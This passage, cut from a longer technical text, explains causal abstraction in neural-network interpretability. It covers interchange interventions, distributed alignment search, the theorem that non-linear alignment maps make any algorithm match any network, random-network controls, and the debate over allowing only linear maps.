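| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns translate the network's values and match what the circuit computes. But a network could get every answer right without comparing the objects in each pair, so we also have to intervene. We run the circuit on (1, 0, 0, 1) and replace B₁ with its value on (1, 1, 0, 0). B₁ changes from 0 to 1, B₂ stays at 0, and C becomes 0. In the network, the same interchange intervention replaces h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 with two zeros. The first hidden layer is then 0, 0, 0, 1, the second is 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 0.01, which translates to 0. Both original inputs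 have the answer 1, so the new answer can't be copied from either.

On inputs of 0s and 1s, p is always 1 − B₁ and q is always 1 − B₂, whichever activations we swap in. The output is 0.01 if p and q differ and 0 if they don't. The network and the circuit therefore agree on every swap, which makes the circuit a constructive abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any match of this kind consists of three steps: dropping variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values. Dropping the second hidden layer takes the network from 13 variables to 9, and merging h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄ leaves 7, as many as the circuit has. Merging values then gives (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0) and (h₁, h₂) = (0, 1) the same label, "different". This loses which object in the pair had the larger number, but nothing later in the network depends on that.

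Merging values also gives better explanations. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. If we say that it pecked because the target was crimson, we suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, if we explain the network's answer on (1, 0, 0, 1) by saying that h₁ was 1 and h₂ was 0, we suggest that swapping x₁ and x₂ would change the answer. If we say instead that both pairs differ, we avoid that suggestion and correctly imply that the answer would change if one of the pairs matched.

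How much detail to leave out is partly a choice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. If they drop the individual swaps, the model describes only the list after each pass. If they also merge the passes, the model goes directly from the unsorted list to the sorted one. This is a correct abstraction of bubble sort, but it also matches any other sorting program.

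### Inputs that the match does not cover

The circuit accepts only 0s and 1s, but the network accepts any numbers. As we might expect, it often compares numbers such as 5 and 7 as well as it compares 0 and 1. On (5, 7, 3, 3), p is 2 and q is 0, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which correctly means "no". On (5, 7, 3, 4), the output is 0, which correctly means "yes".

On (200, 0, 1, 0), p is 200 and q is 1. The output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. Both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes", but the network gives the same output as on (1, 0, 0, 0), where "no" is correct. The formula for y shows that when both pairs differ, the network gives the wrong answer whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other.

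Strictly, this doesn't refute the match, because the function that translates x₁ into A₁ has no value for 200. But it would be wrong to say that the network checks whether two pairs show the same relation without specifying for which inputs. The claim needs an input domain, the set of inputs over which the explanation is meant to hold. The circuit predicts the result of every swap within that domain, but the network may continue to match the circuit well beyond it and then stop matching, as happens here.

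The match has a similar limit at the hidden units. The rule for B₁ gives it the value 1 whenever h₁ equals h₂. Suppose we run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0) and set both h₁ and h₂ to 1. The circuit then has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1, so its answer is "yes". But the network has p = 2 and q = 0, and its output is 0.02, which means "no". No input makes h₁ and h₂ positive together, so the match doesn't have to cover this case. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that a constructive abstraction concerns only interventions that stay within what the network does on its inputs. Interchange interventions on whole groups meet this condition, because the new values of each group come from a real input.

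### Changing the variables first

In the hand-built network, h₁ and h₂ handle only one comparison. Training rarely produces this arrangement. Each unit usually carries part of several pieces of information, and no grouping of the units separates those pieces.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that has only two hidden units. To two decimal places, it computes

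- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and the answer is "yes" if y is above 0. This happens only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes x₁ AND x₂. We might guess that it stores x₁ in h₁ and x₂ in h₂, then combines them. To test this, we run it on (0, 1), where h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, and replace h₁ with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, the network would now have 1 stored for both inputs and answer "yes". But y is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it answers "no".

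The guess fails because the network has turned the point (x₁, x₂) through 20 degrees. We can turn it back by defining

- g₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- g₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Now g₁ equals x₁ and g₂ equals x₂. If we run the network on (0, 1), change g₁ from 0 to 1 and rotate the result forward again, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Then y is 0.08 and the answer is "yes", which matches the algorithm. The network stores the two inputs separately, but we have to change both h₁ and h₂ to change either one.

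A translation, in Geiger, Harding and Icard's terms, is a reversible change of variables, such as this rotation. Each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms, calling an abstraction "local" if each high-level variable has its own separate set of low-level variables and "distributed" if not.

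On this basis Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a principle they call "no computation without abstraction", which says that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. The principle is meant to apply to brains as well as neural networks, and it makes the statement that a network runs an algorithm a claim about the effects of interventions. Its name recalls the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Because the principle gives only a necessary condition, it is compatible with Fodor's view that a computation must also represent something. It sets no limit on how contorted a translation may be.

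Some translations lead to odd interventions. One turns the earlier circuit with D₁ and D₂, in which D₂ already holds the final answer, into the one with B₁ and B₂. Setting B₁ to 1 then corresponds to more than overriding a value, because it fixes D₁ at 1 and also rewrites the rule for D₂ so that it compares only A₃ with A₄. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow such rewriting if the operations behave like ordinary overrides in two ways. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later operation on the same variable must cancel an earlier one. They ask whether we would really want to say that the circuit with D₁ and D₂ runs the algorithm with B₁ and B₂.

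### Searching for the rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to compare two pairs of objects, where each object was a list of random numbers. After training on 1.92 million examples, the networks answered every question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in the training data. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, looking at the weights of such a network gives no insight into whether it runs the circuit with B₁ and B₂.

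Trying every group of units is impractical because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues instead developed distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that makes the network match the simpler algorithm.

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many of the rotated coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
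2. Pick a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be if one variable took its value from the source input.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the layer's activations, copy that variable's coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation slightly so that they agree more often. Repeat with new inputs.

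If R is the rotation, h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, S selects the copied coordinates and K selects the rest, then the third step replaces h_base with

R⁻¹(K R h_base + S R h_source)

The search changes only R, not the network or the algorithm. The result is a score called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and guessing would score 0.5 on this task.

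They tried three algorithms, all of which solve the task. One makes both comparisons and then compares the results. Another makes only the first pair's comparison as a separate step and does everything else at the end. The last stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end. For the first hidden layer, the best scores were

| Algorithm's intermediate variables | After rotation | Best group of neighbouring units | Units closest to the rotation |
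|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Comparison of the first pair | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network therefore makes both comparisons, but along directions that combine several units. The algorithm with one comparison also matches, as expected, because it is the circuit without B₂. These scores are the best of three attempts, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same swaps that they used to fit the rotation. But they fitted the rotation of a small layer on 640,000 examples, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.73 and 1.00.

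All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, so the network's answers alone could not have shown which one it uses. Someone could read every weight and still wrongly believe that the network stores the first object and compares everything at the end.

The best score for both comparisons fell to 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third, probably because the network had already begun to combine them. The score also depended on how much of the layer the search could use. In a layer with 16 units, it was 0.88 when each comparison got one coordinate, 0.97 with two each, and 1.00 with eight each, which uses the whole layer.

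### Scores between chance and 1

Larger models rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and an average score doesn't show on which inputs the two differ. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 Small to compute (a AND b) OR c, where a, b and c are comparisons between symbols in the prompt. They tested whether a certain place in layer 7 holds the final answer. If it does, copying its activations from another input should make the model give that input's answer. This worked in about 78% of swaps.

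One explanation would be that this place holds only c. After a swap, the model would then combine c from the source input with a AND b from the base input. The swap would fail to give the source input's answer only when a AND b differs between the two inputs and c is false in the source input. If a, b and c are each true half the time, a AND b is true for a quarter of inputs, so it differs in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of pairs. The source input's c is false in half of those pairs, so 3/16 of swaps would fail and 13/16, or about 81%, would succeed, which is close to the measured score.

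Li, Tan and colleagues found this pattern by sorting the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps worked. In one group, a AND b was always false, and in the other it was always true. Swaps between the groups often failed. They concluded that their algorithm lacked a variable for a AND b, added it, and repeated the procedure until they had recovered the whole formula. The score of 0.78 came from a location that held a different variable and happened to give the right answer on most pairs of inputs, so it did not show that their hypothesis was approximately right.

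### What a perfect score can hide

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied their method to BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". If the sentences contain a negation, the implication is reversed. A natural algorithm therefore has two variables: whether there is a negation, and whether one word implies the other. In layer 9, this algorithm matched BERT with a score of 1.00.

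They then searched again inside the directions that they had matched to "one word implies the other". Half of those directions held the identity of a single word, with a score of up to 0.98. BERT seems to store the two words side by side there. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the match would be perfect even if BERT computed the relation only in a later layer. In the network that compares pairs, the same search did not find the identity of the first object inside the directions for the first comparison. The score was 0.51, about chance. That network seems to have kept the result of the comparison and discarded the objects.

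They also ran the search on untrained networks, which did no better than guessing on the pairs task. With small hidden layers, no rotation raised the score. But when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, the score rose because the search had many more random connections to exploit. A high score in a large model is therefore weaker evidence of a match unless an untrained network of the same size scores much lower.

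Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear alignment maps, which include rotations, can also produce a match that has little to do with how a trained model works. The search can link a direction that merely distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. A high score is therefore necessary for a real match but not sufficient.

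## When every network matches every algorithm

A rotation has a limited ability to make a network look like an algorithm, but Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of abstraction-under-translation allows any reversible change of variables, however complicated. With that freedom, researchers can match a network to almost any algorithm, so saying that the network runs a certain algorithm tells us only that it gives the right answers. This is implementation triviality, the problem that under loose matching rules every system counts as running every algorithm. Philosophers debated it decades before anyone looked for algorithms inside neural networks.

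### Rocks and automata

On an early account, a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that the system's changes mirror the program's. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that such matches are far too easy to find.

Suppose a program for a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red, changing once a minute. A rock in the sun, measured at the same times, is at 12.0, 12.3, 12.4 and 12.9 degrees. If we label 12.0 and 12.9 "red", 12.3 "green" and 12.4 "amber", the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the program. With different labels, the same rock runs a different program. This works for anything that never returns to exactly the same state. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor.

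The labels cover only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had kept it at 12.1 degrees in the second minute, we would have no label for that temperature, but the program has a rule for every state it can be in. We also matched each program state as a whole, without matching its parts.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter requirement. He described programs as combinatorial state automata, abstract machines whose state is a list of separate values. Each value must have its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the values do. To run the circuit with B₁ and B₂, a system needs one part for B₁ and another for B₂, and a change in either must affect the part for C as the circuit specifies. A single temperature can't meet this requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard intend causal abstraction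 to capture the spirit of the requirement, with interventions as the test. Many philosophers presumed that causal requirements like these would defeat the triviality arguments.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that they don't, if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five conditions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The match is perfect for interchange interventions on any combination of the algorithm's variables, including those that reuse values from earlier interventions. The conditions are

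1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
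5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that transformers turn different texts into different activations, which suggests that language models meet the second condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet it. A language model with a large vocabulary can fail the third condition, since there may be words that no activations would make its most likely next word, but this seems to be rare. Without the fifth condition, the network and the algorithm would give different outputs even before any intervention.

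### A map that does the computing

The proof constructs the alignment map in two steps, which we can follow in a very small network. It reads two bits, x₁ and x₂, and computes

- h₁ := x₁ AND x₂
- h₂ := 2x₁ + x₂
- y := 1 if h₁ > 0.5, otherwise 0

The answer is already in h₁. Nothing uses h₂, which numbers the inputs: (0, 0) is 0, (0, 1) is 1, (1, 0) is 2 and (1, 1) is 3.

Algorithm F solves the same task in a different way. It stores V := x₁ and then computes y := V AND x₂. We wouldn't expect F to match, because no later step of the network combines x₁ with x₂.

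First, we give the activations for each ordinary input number n the new coordinates (n, n), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. We assign the first coordinate to V and leave the second as the spare. V is 1 if the first coordinate is 2 or 3, and 0 if it is 0 or 1.

For the swaps, let the base input be (0, 1), which is number 1, and the source input be (1, 0), which is number 2. Copying V's coordinate from the source gives the pair (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. F takes V = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, so its output is 1. We let (2, 1) stand for unused activations with h₁ = 1, such as h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 19, so the network also outputs 1. Doing the same for the other 11 mixed pairs makes the match perfect.

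We can do this equally well for algorithm G, which stores V := x₁ OR x₂ and outputs 1 if V is 1 and x₁ = x₂.

| Base input | Source input | Pair | F's output | h₁, h₂ under F's map | G's output | h₁, h₂ under G's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0, 18 | 1 | 1, 18 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1, 19 | 0 | 0, 19 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 0, 13 | 0 | 0, 13 |

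F and G disagree about the first two swaps, but each matches the network perfectly under its own map. This happens because we work out the algorithm's answer and put it in h₁, which is all the network reads after a swap. Sofia did something similar when she counted an action as an intervention on B only if the result agreed with her model.

The full proof does this for networks with many layers and infinitely many inputs. Unused activations never run out because there are more real numbers than whole numbers. But computers round numbers, and a 32-bit number has only about 4 billion possible values, so a single coordinate could not identify every possible text. The proof therefore doesn't apply literally to networks in use, and experiments are needed to determine whether training can find such maps.

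### A circuit that already has the answer

The circuit with D₁ and D₂ shows the same thing without any neural network. Since D₂ holds the final answer, we could delete D₁, the comparison of the first two bits, without changing any output. Yet this circuit matches the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, in which that comparison affects the output.

Suppose all four bits are 0, so that D₁, D₂ and C are all 1. To set B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1, we have to change both D₁ and D₂ to 0, because B₂ stays at 1 only if they stay equal. C then becomes 0, as the algorithm predicts, but only because we have overwritten the finished answer.

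Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't run the algorithm. They consider whether an account of representation could exclude the match. On the account they use, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property. They conclude that the circuit does represent whether the first two bits are the same, but through an operation on the circuit rather than any of its states. The circuit counts as using the information the operation carries only because the operation, unlike D₁, changes the output.

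### Training a flexible map

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used groups of units without transforming them, the second used rotations and similar linear maps, and the third was a small reversible neural network, which can learn complicated non-linear maps. They measured interchange intervention accuracy on swaps they hadn't used to train the maps.

The first experiments used networks with 16 units in each layer, on a task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both comparisons matched the networks well in the early layers and much worse in the third, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer. So the finding that the network holds the comparisons in its early layers depended on the kind of map. In networks with random weights, the most flexible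 maps scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They also used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the larger two of four Pythia language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. The non-linear maps matched the algorithm to all four models, and the match was perfect for all four when their weights were random. A model with random weights can't do the task, so the map must have learned to do it.

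The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training began. The linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used networks whose algorithm they had chosen. Each input was three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r record whether the objects in the first, second and third pairs match. The networks had to compute (p AND q) OR (q AND r), which is the same as q AND (p OR r). One algorithm first computes the values of p AND q and of q AND r, while the other first computes the values of q and of p OR r. They trained some networks so that swaps in the second layer had the effects expected under the first algorithm, and trained others to fit the second.

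Linear maps gave a perfect score to the algorithm a network was trained on. The other algorithm scored about 0.75 in networks trained on the first and about 0.65 in networks trained on the second. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared, so the scores no longer distinguished which algorithm a network had learned.

One algorithm for the pairs task stores the identity of the first object. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million swaps, it scored no more than 55% even on those swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them, presumably because it could memorise them.

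This may be because the map would have had to magnify tiny differences in the activations to recover the first object. All 1.28 million inputs they checked had different activations, so the object was still recoverable in principle. But in the first layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two comparisons were only about 0.0006 apart, while the closest for inputs with different comparisons were about 0.011 apart. This fits Geiger, Wu and colleagues' finding that their network kept the comparison and seemed to discard the objects.

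### Many explanations of one small network

The problem has other sources besides flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations.

The researchers first ran every possible sub-network by itself, with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each unit in those 85 as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the units that feed into it. They found 45,543 complete readings, an average of 535.8 for each sub-network.

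They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could hold their variables. One algorithm checks that at least one bit is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first or only the second bit is 1. They found 159 placements with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm. These placements used the network's units directly, without even a rotation.

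Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which no explanation was found. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations with each additional gate, up to four. This suggests that part of the surplus comes from capacity the network doesn't need.

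Some of these explanations are compatible with one another. Two sub-networks can each be sufficient for the right answer, just as either match was sufficient to burn down the forest. Méloux and colleagues also count finding the same algorithm in two different places as a conflict, but the two findings conflict only if someone claims that the algorithm is in just one place. The harder cases are those where the same units support two algorithms with different intermediate steps. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so few swaps could rule out a wrong algorithm.

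Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and examined its last few layers, which had three units each. Those layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked. Nobody can list the explanations of a large language model in this way, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

### Findings in random networks

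In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and by chance it found some whose activity predicted the emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes something similar in neural networks. It uses a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to remove, because even a random network turns different sentences into different activations, and a probe can use those differences.

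The proposed control is to apply the same method to random networks and count how many do as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 0.05 threshold. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. Only the middle layers passed a similar test for parts of speech.

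The same control shows the problem with the non-linear maps for Pythia. If a trained model and 20 random ones all score 100%, p is 21/21, or 1, so the match is no evidence about what training produced.

A finding can also pass this test and still be wrong. If the trained network for p, q and r scores 100% for both algorithms and random networks score 80%, both matches beat the control, but the network learned only one of the algorithms.

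### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a problem that can arise without strange maps or random networks, when a model uses only one of two inputs that are always equal. Suppose a bank's model receives an applicant's salary twice, as x₁ from the employer and x₂ from the tax office, and the two are the same in all the bank's data. The model computes h := 2 × x₁ and approves the loan if h is above 60,000. Someone explains the model by saying that it computes h := 2 × x₂. This explanation predicts every decision correctly. It also correctly predicts what happens if we replace h with its value for another applicant, or swap in that applicant's whole application, because that person's two salaries are equal as well.

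We can refute the explanation by changing x₂ alone. If the explanation were right, h would change, but it doesn't. However, this test creates an applicant with two different salaries, so someone who thinks an explanation only has to cover real applications could reject it. Critics of zeroing object for the same reason, because zeroing can also put a network into a state that no input produces.

Whether they are right depends on what the explanation is meant to cover. If it covers only applicants whose two salaries agree, the evidence supports "the salary affects the decision" and doesn't favour either field. If it is meant to identify which field the model reads, it has to be right about applications where the fields differ. This would matter to the bank if the tax office started sending its figures a year late, because the two salaries could then differ.

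Restricting the inputs can't help identify a unique explanation. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, an explanation that correctly answers every question on a list still does so when some questions are removed. Shortening the list can therefore allow more explanations but never rule any out. In the salary case, adding a single application with two different salaries rules out the wrong explanation.

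### Whether control is enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we could see the theorem as good news, because its proof gives a method for controlling the network in terms that people understand, for example by making it treat two different shapes as the same. The method also lets us change one of the algorithm's variables without changing the others. Interventionists regard this kind of control as the mark of a good causal explanation, so Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a system runs an algorithm whenever the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of it, although they recognise that many people will feel this is wrong.

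The small AND network suggests that this kind of control is easy to achieve. To make the network behave as though V were 1, we have to know what F would output and then choose activations that produce that output. The procedure for G works just as well and sometimes gives the opposite result. From the two procedures we learn only that the network outputs 1 when h₁ is above 0.5, which we could have learned without F, G or V.

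These interventions also give less useful control if nobody can carry them out. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that some may be too complex to perform, and note how hard it was for Sutter and colleagues to find them. A map that makes the pairs network behave as if it stored the first object exists in principle, but training did not find it.

### Allowing only linear maps

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. No rotation can match F to the small AND network. When we swap one rotated coordinate, the activations change in proportion to the difference between the source and the base. If we replace V in (0, 1) with its value from (1, 0), the source and base differ by 1 in h₂ and have the same h₁. If the base is (0, 0) instead, they differ by 2 in h₂ and still have the same h₁. The second swap must therefore change h₁ exactly twice as much as the first. But h₁ starts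 at 0 both times, and to match F it must end above 0.5 after the first swap and not after the second. A similar argument rules out G.

The way networks work also gives a reason to use linear maps. A layer usually starts by computing weighted sums of its input activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. If we can extract a variable only with a complicated function, the network itself may not be able to use it.

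The evidence that networks store information linearly is mixed, partly because people define "linearly" differently. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix as counterexamples. Geiger, Harding and Icard count such features as linear but multi-dimensional, since a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. They say that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, but they accept an example in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. To repeat a sequence, these networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the magnitude along that direction.

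A rule that allows only linear maps is hard to justify without circularity, because someone who searches only for linear representations will find only linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, only the linear scores followed the Pythia model's ability. This inclines them towards the linear view, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too can learn part of the task. The rule would also allow all 159 placements in the XOR network.

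### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the most weight to prediction. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation, we may suppose that she uses an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect her to succeed with arrows too, once she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm describes at most how she handles shapes and faces.

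Huang and colleagues (2025) used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. Locating these variables helped predict how a model would behave on changed versions of a task, including some where other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models were right when they applied an algorithm they already had to the new question.

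Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but it does not guarantee that the map will work on new ones. They describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. In the small AND network, the map for F is a list of 12 mixed pairs and would not cover a thirteenth. Sutter and colleagues also ran a version of the Pythia experiment in which the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. For the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, even complex maps failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

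The test with new names showed which models had learned something, but prediction may not show what they learned. The two algorithms for p, q and r give the same answer on every possible input, so only swaps can distinguish them. The non-linear maps got both algorithms' swaps nearly right on held-out test data, which came from the same source as the training data. A bigger change in the data, like the new names, might have separated the algorithms, but Sutter and colleagues did not report that test for this task.

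### Stating the choice

The title of the blog post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* reflects a different attitude to the problem. If people have to choose the variables, they should state their choices so that others can check them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. Once these are fixed, it is an objective matter which explanation has the smallest error. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them. For instance, a paper about the network trained on p, q and r could say that the first algorithm fits better if the maps must be linear, but that both fit equally well if the maps can be non-linear.

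This doesn't show which maps we should allow. A researcher could still choose the questions or the kinds of explanation to favour a preferred algorithm, but readers could see that choice and treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. They could also test it by adding a question, as with the applicant who has two salaries.

For these simple networks, the choice is less subjective than the blog post's title suggests. People may disagree about whether to describe the small AND network in terms of units or rotated coordinates. But F's map also requires a table of 12 mixed pairs that already contains F's answers, so anyone who saw the table would know that the network wasn't computing those answers.

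### Two kinds of triviality

The triviality claim, that every correct account of a deterministic computation is causal, is about the word "causal" once the variables are agreed on. Implementation triviality is instead about which matches between variables to allow. For example, program P copies a to its output y, and program Q copies b. If we match P's a with Q's b, and P's b with Q's a, the two programs behave identically under every intervention, so P runs Q's algorithm, but b still does not cause y in P.

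So one can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks that "causal" adds nothing to a correct account of the small AND network can still deny that the network runs F. An interventionist who rejects the triviality claim can point out that h₁ affects y and h₂ doesn't, which remains true however many algorithms match the network.

But implementation triviality does weaken the interventionist's reply to the triviality claim when the account is about an algorithm. The reply was that causal claims are informative because they can be false. "Setting b to 0 changes y" can be false because b refers to a particular place in the program. If we may choose any reversible map after seeing the results, though, "the network stores x₁ as V and uses it later" is true of every network that meets the five conditions. The claim can be false again once we settle which maps to allow and test the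 chosen one on inputs we didn't use to find it.
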